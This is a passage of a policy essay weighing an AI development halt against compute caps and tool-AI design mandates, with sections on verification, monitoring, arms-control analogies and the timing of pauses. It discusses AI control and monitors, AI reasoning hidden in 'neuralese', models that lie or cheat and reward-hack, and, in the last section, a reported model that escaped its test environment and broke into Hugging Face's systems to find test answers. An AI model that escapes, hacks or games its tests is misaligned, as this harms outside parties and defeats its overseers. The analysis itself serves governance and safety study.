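Plan A also partly supports the critics. In the scenario, the two governments halt progress in the mid-2030s and can extend the halt indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. A world that could carry out Plan A could therefore stop, which is the critics' second premise. This leaves the reply only as a claim about timing. Governments that would refuse a halt in 2029 might accept one in 2035, after several years of growth and joint inspections, and in the meantime they would need safe ways to build the AI they were allowing. Nate Soares of MIRI hopes for something similar.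 He doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

### Two rules for oil tankers

Scenarios can't show which kind of rule people obey. The treaties against oil pollution at sea offer some evidence, because they applied two kinds of rule to the same industry. The political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared the two kinds in *Regime Design Matters* (1994).

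An empty oil tanker needs extra weight to sail safely, so crews used to fill its cargo tanks with seawater. The water mixed with the remaining oil, and the crew pumped the mixture into the sea before the next loading. Governments first limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage. In the 1970s they added equipment requirements. Large new tankers had to have tanks used only for ballast water, and many ships had to have systems that wash the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water.

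Both rules applied to the same countries in the same period, and owners had good financial reasons to break both. Yet they obeyed the equipment rule far more often than the discharge limits. By 1991, according to Mitchell, about 94% of the tankers built before 1980 and 98% of those built later had the equipment the treaty required. Surveys by oil companies in the 1970s found that tankers discharged several times the legal amount on average, and that ships belonging to independent owners were much worse than the companies' own.

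Mitchell's explanation is that the equipment rule prevented violations instead of catching them afterwards. A captain could pump out oil unseen at night, far from land, but an owner who wanted a ship without separate ballast tanks needed a shipbuilder to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. Port officials could also check a ship's papers and detain the ship, and detention cost the owner far more than the usual fine for a discharge.

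The lesson applies best to choosing between designs. Requiring a person to approve each consequential step resembles the discharge limit, because a hurried firm can break that rule every day without anyone noticing, while requiring that the AI lack certain abilities altogether resembles the ballast tanks. The case supports the claim that rivals will comply with an expensive design requirement that brings them no profit.

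But the case is weak evidence on whether a mandate is easier than a halt, since nobody proposed to stop shipping oil. The equipment also had known effects, whereas nobody can yet say which AI designs are safe enough to require. An official can inspect a ballast tank, but may not be able to tell from a computer program how an AI will behave. Compliance of 94% worked well for the oceans because each cleaner ship reduced the pollution, but the same rate might be worthless for AI if a single violator could cause a catastrophe.

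### Why a halt may be easier to demand

Campaigners have long preferred simple demands. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that "just shut it all down" is simpler than a regime with approvals, and may be closer to what many members of a coalition already want. A commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argues that Plan A is far more complex than Plan S and can fail in many more places, and that recent political momentum favours Plan S.

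Press coverage of Plan A supports this. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the group's prescription as "slow everything down". Semafor described it as a proposal for a temporary pause in frontier research, although in the scenario companies train more AI, and faster, for several years before they pause. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." If readers hear "pause" whichever plan a campaigner proposes, the campaigner faces the political opposition that a halt would provoke, but doesn't get a halt.

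People who already distrust AI might also find it easier to vote for a ban than for Plan A, which is a carefully managed version of what they fear. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and humans hand some authority over to AI a few years later. The same commenter calls that handover "indescribably abhorrent".

A slowdown is also harder to negotiate than a halt in one respect, because it has no obvious limit to agree on, whereas a halt sets the limit at zero. Plan A limits the production of robots as well as chips, and the reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects those limits to be the hardest part to negotiate. An equal allowance for each person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to an allowance based on existing numbers, which would preserve that lead. Officials would also have to define a robot. Within the United States,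 the reviewer expects Democrats to want strict limits to protect jobs and Republicans to want generous ones to create wealth. A limit of zero avoids all of these arguments, although a halt has difficult boundaries of its own, such as which research counts as AI research.

The most serious difficulty is keeping methods secret. Carlsmith's regulator works inside one country because companies can trust it not to pass their methods to competitors. If the United States submitted a safety case to an international regulator with Chinese staff, it would assume that its methods would soon reach Beijing, perhaps to help a covert project. The leading country would in effect have to give up its lead to get approval, which Carlsmith thinks its security officials would find very hard to accept. A halt, by contrast, could in principle leave each country's relative position unchanged.

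Plan A would require companies to publish their research methods. The AI Futures Project accepts that this would "dramatically cut AI company profits" compared with an unrestrained race, and the reviewer expects the American government to dislike losing its advantage. So the claim that companies could go on competing as usual under a mandate is fairly convincing within one country but much weaker between two rival powers.

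Supporters of a shutdown also argue that it, like a design mandate, can be introduced gradually. Both Plan A and Plan S begin with chip tracking, inspections and modest national laws, and a government that had carried out all of Plan A would need only a few more steps to reach a halt. If the plans differ only near the end, the popularity of their final goals matters less in the early years. But governments can stop partway, and costly designs would be most useful in a world that stopped just short of a halt.

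### What lawmakers have done

European lawmakers recently banned one use of AI and postponed requirements for others in the same law. The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose job applicants. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of people into fake nude images. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply.

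This is awkward for the view that requirements always pass more easily than prohibitions. The high-risk duties are the nearest thing in European law to a costly design mandate, though they are much milder than a tool AI requirement or compulsory checking would be. Lawmakers had already voted for these duties but decided that companies could not bear them yet.

The ban is still a poor model for a halt, because it prohibits one use of AI and leaves development alone. A company can comply fully with the ban while training a far more capable model, which a halt would forbid whatever the model was for. The ban also burdens a few disreputable sellers and takes almost nothing from the public, whereas a halt would burden the largest companies in the industry and everyone who hoped to use their next product. In Brussels, the size of the burden and who bore it seem to have mattered more than whether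 the law required something or forbade it.

### What voters say they want

Opinion polls might show how voters compare a required design with a halt, but pollsters seldom ask the same people about both. In a 2025 survey of American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, respondents had a choice about the speed of AI development but no option to stop it. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

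The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. It also found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proved safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

The 73% and the 64% come from different questions, so the nine-point gap does not measure how much more popular regulation is than a halt. The 64% also combines people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions with people who would never accept it. A policy of "not until someone has proved it safe" would halt development now and act as a design mandate later, much like the conditional pause that Karnofsky described. The answers suggest that a halt is less unpopular than politicians may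 assume, and that many of its supporters have in mind a halt that could end with approval.

Neither survey mentioned what the choices would cost. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay cited polls as evidence that the public would back a strongly enforced worldwide pause. Another accepted that people might support a pause on larger models, but doubted they would support one that also stopped better hardware. The second commenter argued that if such a pause lasted more than ten years, it would in effect dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, seriously damage the manufacturer TSMC, destroy many jobs and hurt the stock market. A third replied that the damage would depend on the details, since chip companies might keep their lead by building the monitoring technology the rule required.

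## Whether a design rule is harder to check than a halt

Voters may find a design mandate easier to accept than a halt, but a rule between rival countries works only if each can tell whether the other is obeying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that nations are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. If a mandate takes more inspection than a halt, its advantage with voters matters little between such rivals.

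### What an inspector would have to see

An inspector needs different evidence to check a design rule than to check a halt. The design rule considered here requires Aguirre's tool AI, which may be general and expert as long as it isn't also highly autonomous.

| | Halt | Cap | Tool AI mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector must confirm | Nobody is training a large new model | Each training run stays below the limit | The system can't do long tasks by itself |
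| Evidence | Where the chips are, and whether they are training or serving customers | The same, plus the total computation in each run | Training methods, test results, surrounding software and records of use |
| Must the inspector see the developer's methods? | No | Hardly | Yes, or find a substitute |
| What can go wrong after a visit | A hidden project trains elsewhere | A company splits one run into several | Someone retrains, copies or adds to the system |

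Inspectors checking a halt can start with the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. Under the MIRI treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of suspected sites. Officials would track new chips from the factory. Plan A relies on a similar search, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

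Besides finding the chips, inspectors enforcing a halt must work out what the chips are doing. A halt lets people go on using existing AI, so many chips stay busy, and inspectors must tell whether they are answering customers or training a new model. The traffic between machines can help distinguish the two. Machines that answer questions mostly send and receive short texts, while machines that train a model together keep sending each other updates to the whole model. For a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, one update takes up about a terabyte. If inspectors limited each rack of machines to ten megabytes a second, a single update would take more than a day to send. Some training methods exchange data much less often, so the limit would slow cheating but not prevent it. But inspectors can impose it without learning how any model works.

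A cap also requires measurement. A high-end chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at full speed reach the treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 12 days. Aguirre's higher cap, 10<sup>27</sup>, would take 100,000 of them nearly four months. The inspector needs a trustworthy record of which chips ran and for how long. The inspector also has to track each model across sessions, because a company could stop just below the limit and resume later.

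These calculations favour Aguirre's higher limit, because a cheat would need an enormous site to break it but could break the treaty's limit in a building with 1,000 chips. Even an enormous site might go unnoticed for a while, though. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate that a secret project could have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s before anyone detected it. At full speed, that many chips would pass the treaty's limit in 11 minutes and Aguirre's in eight days.

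An inspector learns almost nothing about whether a system is tool AI by counting the operations used to train it, because an agent and a question-answering system can take the same amount of computation. The inspector can't tell from the finished model either, since it consists of billions or trillions of numbers whose roles nobody fully understands. Tests can prove that a system can work by itself, but if it fails them, the testers may only have missed the right way to bring out the ability. The training data might show that the developer rewarded the system for finishing long tasks, but most companies keep that data secret.

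The software around the model is even harder to check. Someone can write a short program that asks a question-answering system what to do next, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. If the system is good enough, the combination behaves much like an agent, even though the model the inspector approved has not changed.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring between hostile states, acknowledges that totals reveal little about rules such as "use only approved models". It proposes collecting evidence on every job the machines run. Devices on the network cables convert the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the original data. The inspecting country receives only the hashes and later picks some at random. The operator must then feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers, which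 tests it against the rule and releases only an answer in an agreed format.

Random checks work well against a cheat who has to stay hidden. If inspectors examine one job in 1,000, an operator who breaks the rule in 1,000 jobs has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who breaks it in 5,000 jobs has a chance above 99%. But this works only if the sealed computers can recognise a violation. According to the draft, the hardest violation to catch is an approved model doing forbidden work, and a tool running in a loop is an example. Each exchange looks like an ordinary question and answer, with nothing to show that a program asked the question.

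The draft also discusses the risk of false alarms. A hash may fail to match because of cheating or because of a faulty chip, and a government that treats every fault as a violation will soon destroy the agreement. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted with AI systems, points out that people have to judge which it is. That judgment is harder under a design mandate than under a halt, because an odd pattern in a log has more possible innocent explanations than an undeclared hall full of chips.

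A system can also change after it passes inspection. Its owner might train it further, which can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, or copy it to machines that nobody monitors. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, suggests recording a hash of the approved software so that inspectors can compare it with later versions. This would expose changes to the monitored copy, but it wouldn't reveal a second copy, or a program on someone else's computer that sends questions to the system. A halt is much less vulnerable to this problem, because a stolen copy of a model already on sale gives the thief nothing new.

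Evaluators already find designs hard to check, even without hostile governments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked four leading companies whether their models' architectures let them think in "neuralese", an internal code that people can't read, instead of in English. All four said no. But a METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the evaluators had to justify each question in advance, could not ask a company to describe its training in detail, and had to let the companies redact the answers. The researcher adds that several companies have reported accidentally training on their models' written reasoning, although many companies say they intend to limit such training. So a developer can break a design rule by accident, and only someone with a close view of the training would notice.

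### Approving the next stage

A mandate also requires someone to approve each new generation of AI, and rival powers would struggle to find a regulator they both trusted with their methods. A Chinese reviewer who understood an American company's training and safeguards well enough to judge them might also know enough to help someone build the system.

Carlsmith adds that such a leak could shorten the time gained by the agreement, because any method that reached a covert project would speed it up. Sharing safety research seems easier to manage, because each country could present its own safety case without publishing everything behind it. Carlsmith suggests that more neutral reviewers or AI systems might do some of the evaluation, but doesn't claim to know that either would work. One country could also impose limits on a rival without opening its own projects to the rival's review, which would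 avoid most of the sharing but concentrate power in the stronger country.

Plan A's remedy is to give up the secrets. Its supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, compares four arrangements, with rough guesses of how much new knowledge about algorithms would leak under each.

| Arrangement | Who sees the methods | Share that leaks | New training allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | About 67% | Yes |
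| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors in secure sites; outsiders get edited reports | About 47% | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send anything out | About 14% | Yes |
| Shutdown | Nobody needs to | Nothing new to leak | No |

Plan A recommends the first arrangement. All frontier research would take place in special data centres, where American and Chinese monitors make sure each company logs its work. The public could read the code, the experiments and the AI systems' written reasoning. The trained models and much of the training data would stay inside, and everything leaving would pass through a public channel of about one megabyte a second. A two-terabyte model would take more than three weeks to send, in full view, while a description of a new training method would take seconds. The leak estimate is below 100% because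 some progress consists of huge datasets, which don't spread as easily as ideas.

This would make a design rule far easier to enforce. Rival companies could search the logs for violations, and they have the expertise and motive to do so. The METR researcher thinks checking whether a company follows an agreed practice would become "almost trivial". Companies would also have less reason to break the rule. A firm that developed neuralese would make its models harder to monitor without gaining a lasting advantage, because its competitors would see the method at once.

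But the publication rule covers research data centres and leaves most use private. Data centres that serve customers would run only approved models, and would have to log only work in dangerous fields, such as building robots or research relevant to engineered pandemics. Most other customers could use models somewhat behind the frontier without leaving any record. Plan A permits agents, so it doesn't need to catch people who turn a tool into one. A tool AI mandate would need to catch them, and they would do this in the data centres that serve customers.

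The supplement concedes a drawback besides the lost profits and the smaller American lead. Companies might avoid studying their own models' misbehaviour if they had to publish the results. The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks under Plan A because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. Someone who ranked those dangers the other way would choose one of the more secretive arrangements, and would then have to rely on a small group of auditors to enforce the design rule.

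The supplement requires only declarations of computing power and physical inspections to verify a shutdown, without access to the contents of the machines. So even the most detailed alternative to a halt treats a halt as easier to check. Scher and colleagues admit that even their treaty might leak sensitive information. Officials would enforce its limits on research partly by interviewing researchers, who could hardly prove that they weren't using banned methods without describing their work.

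### A warning from arms control

Negotiators over weapons have met the same difficulty. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. Let $\tau$ be the chance that monitoring exposes cheating in a given period. A deal with inspections can hold only if

$$\underline{\tau} \le \tau \le \overline{\tau}.$$

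The lower limit, $\underline{\tau}$, is the least monitoring that deters cheating. It rises when cheating would be quick or bring a large advantage. The upper limit, $\overline{\tau}$, exists because inspectors learn about more than compliance, such as where a base is weakly defended. Above it, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If the lower limit is higher than the upper one, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

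Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in different settings. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the information to overthrow its government, even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

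A government could try to prevent nuclear weapons by banning the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Producing it takes large plants and a long time. Or the government could allow production and ban building bombs from the material, which people can do quickly at many military bases and disguise as tests of ordinary explosives. A ban on large training runs resembles the first rule, and a tool AI mandate resembles the second. The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets may be even harsher for AI. A missile inspector might notice secrets that happen to be near the missile, whereas an AI inspector who checks a design has to study the methods a rival wants.

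The model also gives one reason a halt could be harder to check than a design rule. A few hidden warheads help a state more when the limit is zero than when it is 100, so a limit of zero takes closer monitoring. A halt likewise increases the reward for cheating, because a hidden project only has to overtake rivals that have stopped.

The upper limit can move. Coe and Vaynman expect a milder trade-off at civilian sites in open societies, which fits American data centres better than Chinese ones. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that states that expect deception sometimes risk intensive inspection during domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader. Sealed computers could also help by releasing only a yes or a no, which would reveal whether a state was complying and little else. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that participants at a Berkeley workshop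 mostly agreed on a first version of such a system. The operator would declare its jobs, and the other side would check them with added devices and a group of computers that could send out very little data. The participants were still writing up the design, so it is too early to say whether it would withstand a hostile government.

### How every rule weakens with time

All three rules lose force as AI methods become more efficient. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If a leader has paused and a hidden project has a fraction $f$ of its computing power, the project catches up after

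$$T = 8 \times \log_2(1/f) \text{ months.}$$

| Hidden project's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |
| 1% | 33 months | 53 months | 93 months |

The estimate is two years old in a fast-moving field, and a pause would change the rate. Progress would probably slow if fewer people worked on AI and had fewer chips for experiments, but AI systems that did the research could speed it up. If the halving time fell to 4 months, a project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up in 13 months.

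Under a halt, a hidden project advances relative to everyone else and becomes harder for inspectors to find. After 53 months, a training run that once took 1,000 chips for 12 days would take ten chips.

Companies that obey a cap also weaken it over time. After 27 months, a run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with ten times the limit at the start. To hold abilities steady, regulators would have to cut the cap by almost two-thirds every year. Carlsmith thinks limits could tighten this way, but each cut would affect smaller companies and universities that the original cap did not affect.

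Under a mandate, the more the required design reduces capability, the smaller the hidden project that can overtake legal ones. Suppose the design makes legal systems only as capable as ordinary ones trained with a fifth of the computation. A hidden project that ignores the rule and has 10% of the leader's computing power is then behind by a factor of two instead of ten. It would catch up in eight months if legal projects stood still, but would stay behind by the same factor if they kept improving at the same pace. If the design instead made legal systems only as capable as ordinary ones trained with a twentieth of the computation, the hidden project would be ahead from the first day. Leaks make this worse, since any published method that halves the computation needed gives the hidden project the equivalent of eight months of progress.

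Slowing the research itself would protect all three rules, but the AI Futures Project considers limits on computing power easier to enforce than limits on algorithms. Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret research "extremely scary". He thinks a large coalition could prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but probably not for decades.

### Designs that inspectors can check from outside

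An inspector can check a design without seeing the developer's methods if the design's safety depends on something physical or countable, such as Aguirre's limit on how fast a model may run, slow links between racks, or a rule that a data centre may send out only text. A government that can already tell training from serving, as a halt requires, would need little more to enforce these rules.

Narrow systems are nearly as easy to check if inspectors can trace the training data, because a model trained only on weather records can't plan a cyberattack. The United Nations brief lists training data among the things that states could verify now or soon. If a mandate requires a second AI to check every step, random samples could show that the checker ran, but not that it worked well. Similarly, a record of human approvals could show that people approved the steps, but not that they reviewed them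 well.

An inspector can't check from outside whether a model's reasoning is readable, because that requires seeing how the model thinks. Publication would solve this problem, and sealed computers might. General tool AI is the hardest to check, since even a complete view of its training wouldn't show what people later do with it. Checking also gets harder once AI runs outside data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, face severe political challenges.

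For general tool AI, the critics are largely right about hostile governments, since two governments that could check a tool AI mandate could check a halt more easily. Their argument is weaker for designs that inspectors can verify by counting chips, limiting connections or tracing data. Within one country, the difference in difficulty matters less for any design, because a government can demand to see a company's methods and punish an official who leaks them.

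## What a pause would be used for

Even if the critics are right that any world able to impose a costly safety design could also halt AI development, governments would still have to decide what to allow after the halt. If developers went back to their earlier methods, the halt would only have postponed the danger. But the halt would also have removed the usual reason for rejecting costly designs, since a developer that cannot be overtaken does not need to be fast. The critics' third premise, that a pause is at least as safe as a costly design, does not account for what happens after the pause.

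### Why the time is limited

Carlsmith expects any pause to end, probably before everyone is ready, because governments change and secret research is hard to detect. He concludes that a pause should mainly be used for alignment research on real AI systems, with AI doing much of the work because human researchers are too few and too slow. The rules would therefore have to let safety researchers use capable models and enough computing power to run them.

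He also rejects the idea of one long pause followed by unrestricted development. Under the approval system he favours, the restraints would stay in force after each new stage. Regulators would weigh the downsides of waiting each time, and might accept a lower standard if hidden projects were catching up. For the same reason, he is wary of requiring a formal proof of safety or a near-universal scientific consensus.

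If a pause allowed some systems to be approved, a costly design would be a natural first candidate. Carlsmith treats both a global pause and Aguirre's tool AI as stages on the way to a fuller solution. He thinks neither would work permanently, because the restrictions would be hard to sustain and giving up the main benefits of advanced AI forever could itself be a catastrophe. He accepts that a halt with no provision for approvals could still be worth having.

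### People instead of machines

Yudkowsky and Soares would use a pause to enhance human intelligence, because they think today's best scientists aren't clever enough to align superintelligence. The enhanced researchers would then work on the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Someone has to invent and apply the enhancement, and the enhanced people then have to do the research at human speed. If the enhancement has to begin before birth, they must also grow up first. Carlsmith adds that enhanced people might seek power for themselves, much as a misaligned AI might.

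A pause could also be used to develop whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a human brain closely enough to keep the person's abilities and motives. An emulated scientist could think faster than a living one and be run as many copies. Carlsmith believes the technology is far off, but notes an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much larger effort might bring it sooner. The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* gives a very tentative guess that it would take three to five years after the arrival of powerful AI, with spending that might reach trillions of dollars.

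That estimate depends on AI doing most of the research. People who want emulations because they distrust AI would first need AI they could trust with the neuroscience. The roadmap suggests keeping untrustworthy AIs under tight control at first, using them to develop AIs that don't secretly plot against their makers, and then giving those the brain research. So this route needs safe designs too, and only slow biological enhancement could do without them.

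A world could also decide never to build superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks this would be a serious mistake, and that no agreement would be strict enough to make it possible. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful about an agreement. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because people will be able to see the danger in the systems they already have. Keeping such an agreement for centuries is harder than reaching it, but a world that kept it would have more use for costly designs than any other, since limited, safe AI would be the best it ever had.

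### The alignment programme in *AI 2040*

Plan A halts progress in the mid-2030s to leave time for alignment research. Kokotajlo explained the order of work in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, where he also compared safety costs to seat belts.

The work begins with control, which means preventing harm from AIs that nobody yet trusts. Several AIs from different companies monitor everything an AI does, while specialist teams train other AIs to get past the monitors and then fix the weaknesses they find. Researchers then study why the controlled AIs lie or cheat, change the training, and test again. Kokotajlo hopes a few years of this would produce AIs that are honest as far as anyone can tell, though their honesty in untested situations would not be guaranteed.

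Those AIs would then do the harder research. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them, thinking 100 times faster than people, designing new kinds of system whose good behaviour they might be able to prove. He doubts that human researchers alone would finish this work in a decade, but thinks the AIs might do it in a few years.

The AI Futures Project wrote its alignment roadmap for Plan C, a less favourable case in which there is no agreement to slow down and a responsible company has a lead of one to twelve months. The company improves its AI until the AI could take over both AI development and safety research if it were trustworthy. Then the company stops improving it, uses most of the remaining lead to make it trustworthy, and hands over the work. The company relies on tests of its safeguards and of the AI's behaviour, and on experiments with models deliberately made misaligned. The AI Futures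 Project calls the roadmap a very rough draft and says its most likely result is arguably that misaligned AI takes over.

Comparing the two programmes shows which steps depend on a slowdown.

| Step | What makes it costly | Could a company do it while racing? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing safeguards against AIs that try to defeat them | Staff and computing power for every new model | Yes, in a basic form |
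| Studying deliberately misaligned models | Researchers' time | Yes |
| Removing faulty exercises from training data | Checking enormous collections of tasks | In part |
| Having rivals' AIs monitor every action | Several times the running cost, and rivals' cooperation | Hardly |
| Keeping the AI's reasoning in readable language | Perhaps five times the computation | Only until rivals stop doing it |
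| Redesigning and retraining AI so that people can understand it | Repeated fresh starts | No |
| Developing systems with provable behaviour | Years of research, mostly by trustworthy AI | No |

Companies have little time to fix some simple problems, such as faulty training exercises. Some coding exercises have no honest solution, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies remove these exercises when they find them, but Kokotajlo thinks competition keeps this work from being a top priority.

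A developer that kept its models' reasoning readable while its competitors did not could quickly fall too far behind. Models that reason in words depend on what they have written, so a monitor can read most of any complicated plan. A model using neuralese would instead pass its internal state forward directly. Kokotajlo suggests, as an illustration, that this might be five times as efficient. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a developer that gave up a factor of five would fall about 19 months behind, and few companies have a lead that long. During a pause, every developer can give up the same factor, so none falls behind the others.

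The later stages depend on the middle one. Kokotajlo reports that researchers at MIRI expect officials to approve AIs that merely seem honest, in which case the huge workforce would work against its employers. A pause gives people more time to look for deception but doesn't give them a way to recognise it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if Plan A happens.

### What another year of waiting costs

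About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Carlsmith assumes a 0.1% chance each year (roughly 10% over a century) of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic. Suppose safe superintelligence would remove both dangers. Then, for people alive today, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the goal is humanity's long-term survival, the reduction must exceed about 0.1 points.

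For example, if a year of research lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 20% to 18%, waiting loses 60 million lives and saves 160 million on average. Carlsmith thinks gains above these thresholds would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue for short delays. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, so on this measure launching immediately is better than never launching, even if the chance that everyone dies is almost 97%.

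The more realistic choice is how long to wait. Let $p_0$ be the risk from AI today, $r$ the rate at which research reduces it, $m_0$ the yearly death rate during the wait and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch. In Bostrom's basic model the best waiting time is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a middling pace. If it falls very fast the job is soon done, and if it hardly falls there is little to wait for.

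Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5% because, if constant, it would give people 40 more years on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, although he hasn't fully traced the disagreement. In fact, 0.75% of people die each year, so Carlsmith's lower figure is better for a delay of a few years. Over several decades, today's population would age and its death rate would rise, which makes Bostrom's figure more reasonable.

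The choice matters a great deal. The table applies the formula to a risk that falls by a tenth each year. The last row counts only humanity's survival and assumes that superintelligence would end all other existential risk.

| Yearly background risk | Best wait if AI risk starts at 20% | Best wait if it starts at 4% | AI risk at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 8 months | None | 19% |
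| 0.75% (Carlsmith's death rate) | 11 years | None | 6% |
| 0.1% (other existential catastrophes) | 29 years | 14 years | 0.9% |

Bostrom's fuller models account for factors such as a preference for earlier benefits and the way safety research speeds up and then slows down. In these models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years, after developers have the dangerous system but before they deploy it widely. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point because researchers could finally study the system itself. He advises moving quickly until then.

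Carlsmith's main objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations, which he calls a glaring moral omission. He also doubts that it describes what living people want, since few of them organise their lives around surviving until superintelligence arrives. Bostrom acknowledges that future generations are left out. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that an analysis of existential risk was set aside and might never be done. Some people dispute how much that analysis should count, and *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* questions the moral reasoning behind it. Bostrom also argues that older people should prefer an earlier launch. But Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58 in *Full speed ahead*, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65 and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

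In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more risk. In the table, waiting is likewise worthwhile at risks of 0.9% or more for humanity's survival, but only at 6% or more for the people now alive.

### How a ready design changes the end date

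The risk at which waiting is no longer worthwhile, shown in the last column, doesn't depend on the starting risk, so a design that researchers had already tested could shorten a pause. Suppose a costly design reduced the risk from 20% to 4% on the day the pause began. At the death rate Carlsmith uses, people alive today would do best to use the design immediately instead of waiting 11 years. If only humanity's survival mattered, the best wait would fall from 29 years to 14.

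An agreement might not last 14 years, let alone 29. If it collapsed after five, the risk would by then have fallen from 20% to about 12% without the design, and from 4% to about 2.4% with it. The 2.4% figure assumes that developers would still use the design once they were racing again, which is a big assumption because racing developers want to drop costly designs.

The calculation also assumes that the design delivers everything superintelligence would. Tool AI probably wouldn't, so governments might approve it while keeping the ban on more dangerous systems. If tool AI improved medicine, the world could reasonably wait longer for superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years might then make sense, with total deaths equal to less than ten years' worth at present rates. But Bostrom expects medical gains to arrive slowly, because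 new treatments need clinical trials. Carlsmith also notes that the spread of dangerous biological knowledge could raise the background risk during a pause.

A ready design could also end a pause too early. Binder warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors tolerate larger gambles. A government that considered only its living citizens might go ahead at 6%, even though the interests of later generations called for more years of work. The 4% in the example would also be an estimate, quite possibly by people who wanted to proceed. So research that shows how safe a design is may be more useful than research that makes a promising design slightly better.

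### Whether researchers could learn anything

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would damage alignment research, because engineers improve complicated systems by testing them, finding faults and trying again, and a pause would limit researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Belrose wrote that before 2020, alignment researchers had no general AI to experiment on and produced mostly theory that proved of little use.

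The argument was stronger in 2023, but models are now capable enough to misbehave in ways that matter. The 80,000 Hours interview describes an OpenAI model that used previously unknown software flaws to escape from a test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to find the answers to its test. Researchers could study failures like that for years without a stronger model.

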